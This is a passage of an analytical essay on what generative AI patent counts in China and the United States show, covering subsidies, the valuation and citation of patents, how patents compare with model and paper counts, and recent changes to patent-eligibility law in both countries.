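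Generative AI patenting in China grew rapidly after the mid-2021 deadline for ending subsidies for applications, which suggests that those subsidies were not the main reason for filing. The number of new patent families from inventors in China grew by 64% a year between 2023 and 2025, and applicants must have filed nearly all of the added ones after the deadline. However, the boom that followed ChatGPT could easily hide a smaller drop, and some incentives remain. For instance, companies with patents find it easier to qualify for a lower tax rate as high-technology enterprises.

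Thomas and Murdick saw signs in 2020 that the quality of Chinese patents was improving. ITIF, writing later, still describes many of them as relatively poor, though it mentions evidence that China is working on the problem.

### What investors think AI patents are worth

Fang and colleagues tried to test the subsidy argument on AI patents specifically. They reasoned that investors would care little about a patent filed only to collect a subsidy, so its owner's share price should barely react.

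Fang and colleagues used a method from a 2017 study of US companies by Kogan and colleagues. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its shares rise by 0.5% in the few days around the grant of a patent, while the market rises by 0.3%. The extra 0.2% is worth $20 million. If the company received two patents that day, the method assigns $10 million to each. It then corrects for random movements in the share price and for investors already expecting the patent office to grant many of these patents. Fang and colleagues took the existing estimates for US companies and made their own for listed Chinese ones.

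Fang and colleagues found that AI patents in both countries were worth more on average than other patents, in all seven branches of AI they examined. In the United States the difference was largest in machine learning, planning and natural language processing. In China it was largest in natural language processing, knowledge processing and vision. They conclude that the Chinese result is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies file only for the subsidies.

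That conclusion is probably right for the companies in their sample, but the test is weaker than it looks. The method assumes that every patent has a positive value, so it could never show that Chinese patents are worthless. The only evidence is the difference in value between AI patents and others, and some of that difference may reflect which companies own them. A 0.2% rise in share price is worth a hundred times as much at a company worth $1 trillion as at one worth $10 billion, so if larger companies own more of the AI patents, those patents will look more valuable even if investors react no more strongly to them. Fang and colleagues compare simple averages, which don't rule this out.

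Company size also affects the comparison between the countries. The average US patent is worth more than the average Chinese one, but Fang and colleagues attribute this to the larger American stock market, so the difference is weak evidence of which country has the better inventions. Their charts for the two countries can't be compared directly, because the American values are in 1982 dollars and the Chinese ones in 1990 yuan.

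The biggest limitation is that only listed companies have a share price. Huawei, one of the three largest owners of Chinese AI patents in this data, is not listed, and neither are universities. In *Owning the Intelligence*, six of the world's 20 largest owners of AI patents are Chinese universities, and none are universities from other countries. Universities are also probably the most likely to hold patents without commercial value, because researchers can use patents to meet targets or win promotion and rarely have to sell anything.

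### Do private companies use state-sector patents?

To assess the patents that the stock market can't value, Fang and colleagues looked at who cites them. If private companies in China build on the patents of universities and state-owned enterprises, those patents presumably contain something useful. For each type of owner, they divided its share of the citations by its share of the available patents, then scaled the results to add up to 1.

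AI patents by private Chinese companies scored 0.467 for citing other private companies, 0.321 for citing state-owned enterprises and 0.212 for citing universities and other research institutions. The two state-sector scores add up to 0.533. Fang and colleagues conclude that private companies are more likely to cite the state sector than each other, and that state-sector patents are therefore not "junk". SCCEI repeats the comparison in its brief.

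But the state sector's score is the sum of the scores for two groups, state-owned enterprises and universities and institutes, while private companies are a single group. The scores already account for how many patents each group has, so a company with no preference would give each of the three groups 0.333, or 0.667 for the state sector. The state sector's actual score is lower, at 0.533. For an equal number of available patents, private companies cite each other about 1.5 times as often as they cite state-owned enterprises and 2.2 times as often as they cite universities and institutes.

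State-owned enterprises score 0.321 in AI, which is almost exactly what they would score if private companies had no preference, and higher than their 0.287 in other fields. Boeing and colleagues also used a text-based measure that doesn't depend on citations, and found that the patents of state-owned enterprises were more important than those of private companies in almost every year.

The evidence for the quality of Chinese university patents is much weaker. American companies cite research institutions' patents almost as readily as each other's, with scores of 0.475 and 0.525, where 0.5 for each would mean no preference. Private companies in China cite university and institute patents less than half as often as each other's, again for an equal number of patents. If China has a large stock of low-value AI patents, its universities are the most likely source.

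## What patents show about AI competition

Some of the best-known AI developers own hardly any patents. By late 2025 OpenAI had made 35 patent filings worldwide, according to WIPO. In generative AI alone, the Chinese internet company Tencent had 2,702 patent families, the insurer Ping An 2,240 and the power company State Grid 1,144.

The table compares ten organisations' patent families with the number of "notable" AI models they released in 2025. The model counts come from Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index. The chapter uses a list from the research group Epoch AI, which picks models by hand for reasons such as advancing the state of the art or being cited in many papers. A dash means the organisation is not among the 20 in Stanford HAI's chart.

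| Organisation | Generative AI patent families, 2014–2025 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 2,985 | – |
| Tencent | 2,702 | – |
| Ping An | 2,240 | – |
| Baidu | 1,902 | 1 |
| State Grid | 1,144 | – |
| Alphabet (Google) | 1,083 | 12 |
| Alibaba | 805 | 11 |
| ByteDance | 789 | 3 |
| Nvidia | 497 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 35 (all filings) | 19 |

Anthropic released seven notable models and xAI five, but neither is on WIPO's list of the 25 largest patent owners, the smallest of which has 349 patent families. Google and Alibaba do well in both models and patents, so building leading models doesn't rule out patenting.

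### Why some companies patent and others keep secrets

WIPO thinks OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. Suppose a developer finds a way to halve the cost of training a model. To patent it, the developer has to explain how it works, and the patent office will usually publish the explanation, often before deciding whether to grant a patent. Competitors can then use the method freely in any country where the developer hasn't filed. Even where the developer has a patent, it may struggle to prove that a competitor used the method inside a data centre, and by then the field may have moved on to a better method.

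Secrecy doesn't protect a method from competitors who discover it independently, and employees who leave take their knowledge with them. Still, leading developers seem to prefer secrecy. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's data, 80 were released without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most resource-intensive models.

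Patents are more useful for features that users can see, because those are harder to keep secret. OpenAI's filings fit this pattern. WIPO finds that they cover things like interfaces, image generation and text editing, not the basic design of OpenAI's models.

A company that applies AI in another business has less to lose from publication. According to WIPO, State Grid's growing portfolio reflects its use of generative AI to run the grid efficiently, predict when equipment needs maintenance and plan infrastructure. State Grid's income doesn't depend on having better AI than anyone else, and it can file a separate application for each new use. A large portfolio can also help a company negotiate if a competitor accuses it of infringement. Companies in China also have the official incentives to file.

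WIPO's data suggest that patents on uses of AI are common. WIPO sorts patent families by five types of model, such as large language models. For 2025, the counts for those types add up to about 26,300, out of a total of 37,808 families, so at least 30% of families have no identified model type. WIPO says this is because some patents describe what the AI is for and not the model behind it.

A single company can greatly affect a country's count. SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment company, applied for nearly all of its patent families in 2023. When they became public in 2025, they made up over 80% of the increase in Japan's annual total since 2023. Without them, Japan would have had about 860 families in 2025, and its annual growth would have been around 47% instead of 210%, putting it below China's 64%.

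### Patents compared with models and papers

China received about six AI patent grants for every American one in 2024, yet the United States released more notable models in 2025. The AI Index chapter counts 50 American and 30 Chinese models, while Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter lists 59 and 35. Both counts give the US a lead of about 1.7 to 1. Stanford HAI doesn't explain why they differ, but the chapter uses a copy of Epoch AI's database from 12 February 2026, and the web page probably uses a later one, since Epoch AI keeps adding models from earlier years.

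Model counts have some of the same weaknesses as patent counts. OpenAI released 19 of the 50 American models, so one company's release schedule can change the national total, much as SoftBank changed Japan's patent count. A small update can count as much as a major advance, and the total doesn't measure how far apart the best models are.

China published 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024 and the United States 7.3%, though the country was unknown for 39% of papers. Among the 100 most-cited papers of each year, the US had 64 and China 33 in 2021, but by 2024 the US had 46 and China 41. China's lead is largest in patents, smaller in papers, and absent in highly cited papers and notable models. Patent counts are a poor measure of who is building the most advanced AI, because several of the companies building it hardly patent at all.

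### Patents as a measure of how AI spreads

There is a good argument that this comparison measures the wrong thing, because most of the economic benefit of a technology comes from using it. A country could lag in building models but gain more from them if its factories, banks and power companies adopted AI sooner. Those businesses wouldn't need domestic models, because developers such as Meta and DeepSeek let anyone download theirs. Model rankings don't measure adoption, but patents on uses of AI might.

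Several of the largest patent owners fit this argument. About three-quarters of State Grid's generative AI families were published in 2024 and 2025. China Southern Power Grid, China Mobile and the German engineering company Bosch are also among WIPO's top 25 owners.

In the data from Fang and colleagues, China also has a much broader mix of patent owners. The ten largest owners of US AI patents are all big technology and electronics companies, led by IBM and Microsoft. In China, five of the ten largest are universities and a sixth is State Grid, a state-owned company. AI patenting has also spread geographically in China, where the share of patents from outside the ten cities that led early on rose from 13% to 26%.

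Fang and colleagues describe Chinese AI patenting as "more geographically diffuse" than American AI patenting. Their own measure doesn't support this, because about half of US AI patents come from outside the ten original American hubs. The US and Chinese percentages aren't fully comparable, since the hubs date from the late 1970s in the US and the early 2000s in China. They only show that AI patenting has been spreading faster in China recently.

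The bigger problem is that a patent shows someone worked out a use for AI, not that anyone has adopted it. State Grid can use its inventions on its own network, so its patents are fairly good evidence of adoption. Universities make up half of the Chinese top ten, and they usually can't put their inventions into use themselves.

Patent counts also leave out companies that buy AI instead of developing it. A thousand American hospitals might subscribe to software from one supplier with a handful of patents, while ten Chinese power companies that each develop their own system might file for hundreds. Two countries that use AI equally could therefore have very different patent counts. Surveys of how many companies use AI, and for what, would measure its use more directly.

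### Whose patents do inventors build on?

Fang and colleagues also used citations to measure how much each country's inventors rely on the other's work. Raw totals are misleading here, because the number of Chinese patents available to cite has grown so quickly. For Chinese AI patents in a given year, they therefore calculate:

reliance on US patents = (citations to US patents ÷ US patents available) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ Chinese patents available)

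The available patents are all those granted before that year, in any field. Suppose Chinese AI patents make 100 citations to a pool of 1,000 US patents and 400 citations to a pool of 8,000 Chinese ones. That is 0.1 citations per US patent and 0.05 per Chinese patent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives 2. US patents are cited twice as often on average, even though Chinese patents get four times as many citations in total. A result of 1 would mean no preference. For citations made by US AI patents, the Chinese rate is divided by the US rate.

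Fang and colleagues find that Chinese AI patents rely on US patents more than other Chinese patents do, while US AI patents rely on Chinese patents less than other US patents do. Reliance has risen in both directions since about 2005, and they see little sign of the two countries separating in AI.

Han and colleagues introduced the measure in a 2024 study, which found that links between the countries had weakened in recent years across technology as a whole. Fang and colleagues suggest that AI may differ from older industries. But in their results the measure also rises for non-AI patents, so the disagreement can't be only about AI.

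Stanford HAI describes the opposite imbalance, in which US filings often cite Chinese patents and Chinese filings cite US ones far less. Both could be right in principle. US patents have much longer reference lists, so they could cite Chinese patents more in total even if their citations are strongly skewed toward American ones. The data also differ, since Stanford HAI uses PATSTAT and counts only citations to AI patents, while Fang and colleagues use Google Patents and count citations to patents in every field.

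However, a simpler explanation is that Stanford HAI's sentence probably has the direction of the citations backwards. *Owning the Intelligence* gives citation counts from the AI Index's own data up to 2023. Foreign patents cited Chinese AI patents about 60,600 times. Japan, South Korea and the EU made 17,200 of these citations, so US patents made at most 43,400. Chinese patents cited AI patents from the United States, Japan, South Korea and the EU about 219,000 times in total. As long as at least a fifth of those citations went to US patents, Chinese patents cite American ones more than the reverse.

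The imbalance that Fang and colleagues found is therefore probably real, and their method may even understate it. Their US pool goes back to 1976 and includes many old patents that hardly anyone cites now, which lowers the apparent reliance on US work. But it is less clear that the imbalance shows dependence, because examiners add many of the citations and Americans can easily miss patents written in Chinese.

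### Patent counts and patent law

American policymakers have used China's patent totals to argue for changes to US law. For example, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2021) wrote in *Intellectual Property*, a chapter of its final report to the president and Congress, that China received about three times as many patent applications as the United States in 2019, across all fields of technology. The chapter's own chart, which uses figures from Thomas and Murdick, shows a ratio of 2.3 to 1.

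The commission mentioned doubts about quality, didn't treat the totals as proof that China was ahead, and wanted the government to counter the "narrative" that China had won. But it argued that the volume would hurt American inventors regardless of quality. An invention has to be new compared with everything already published anywhere, so each Chinese application gives US examiners more to search and could block an American patent. This concern is reasonable, and it applies even to applications that never become patents.

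The commission's argument about US law is weaker. It said that court rulings had denied protection to important AI inventions and pushed inventors towards secrecy, and it asked the president to order a plan for reform. China's lead in applications is poor evidence for this, because Chinese officials encouraged filing and applications grew in every field. Fang and colleagues classed about a fifth of US patents in 2023 as AI patents, so US law clearly didn't prevent large-scale AI patenting, though it may have blocked some valuable patents.

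The rulings that worried the commission concern what kinds of invention can be patented. Under the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice*, a court first asks whether a patent claims an abstract idea. If so, the patent is valid only if it adds an inventive concept. In April 2025 a federal appeals court applied this test to machine learning for the first time, in *Recentive v. Fox*. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025) explains that using a generic machine learning technique in a particular setting is not patentable without a specific improvement to the technique. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive's Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025).

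In September 2025, a USPTO appeals panel decided in *Ex parte Desjardins* that an improvement to AI itself can qualify for a patent. The application in that case still faced rejection as obvious, but the USPTO made the ruling binding on later panels (*PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision*, 2025). The office then added the decision to its manual for examiners, as JD Supra's *PTAB Reverses § 101 Rejection Under Desjardins Framework* describes. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026), by February 2026 the office was treating AI inventions more favourably than it had in years.

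Courts don't have to follow the USPTO, so they can still strike down patents that it grants under the new approach. The Supreme Court shows little interest in changing the test. On 16 November 2026 it turned down two more cases about computer-related inventions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*).

Congress could settle the matter by passing the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which would replace the courts' exceptions with a fixed list of exclusions but leave other requirements, such as novelty, unchanged (A&O Shearman, 2026). Innovation Alliance (2026), which campaigns for the bill, still presents it as a way to compete with China. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, former USPTO director Andrei Iancu urged Congress to pass it (Iancu, 2026). Another witness, Lee (2026), warned that undoing *Alice* would probably bring back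 expensive lawsuits from companies that make their money by enforcing patents. He cited an estimate that these lawsuits cost businesses nearly $30 billion a year before the ruling.

China has also revised its rules through new CNIPA guidelines, which took effect on 1 January 2026. They clarify how examiners should assess AI inventions, according to EPO's *China Patent Examination Guidelines 2026*. Banner Witcoff's *China and U.S. Signal Openness to AI Patents in the AI Race* (2025) describes the Chinese and U.S. patent offices as more flexible than before. But China has become stricter in one respect. According to Managing IP's *Analysing China's stricter examination standards for AI-related patent applications*, Chinese examiners must now consider ethical problems. These could include how a developer obtained its training data.

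These rules affect what the patent counts measure. *Recentive* makes it harder to patent the use of an established machine learning method in a new industry, and such patents would best show AI spreading through the economy. If CNIPA grants them more readily, part of China's lead in applied AI comes from the law rather than greater use of the technology. The USPTO's new approach could also raise the number of US grants over the next few years without any increase in invention.
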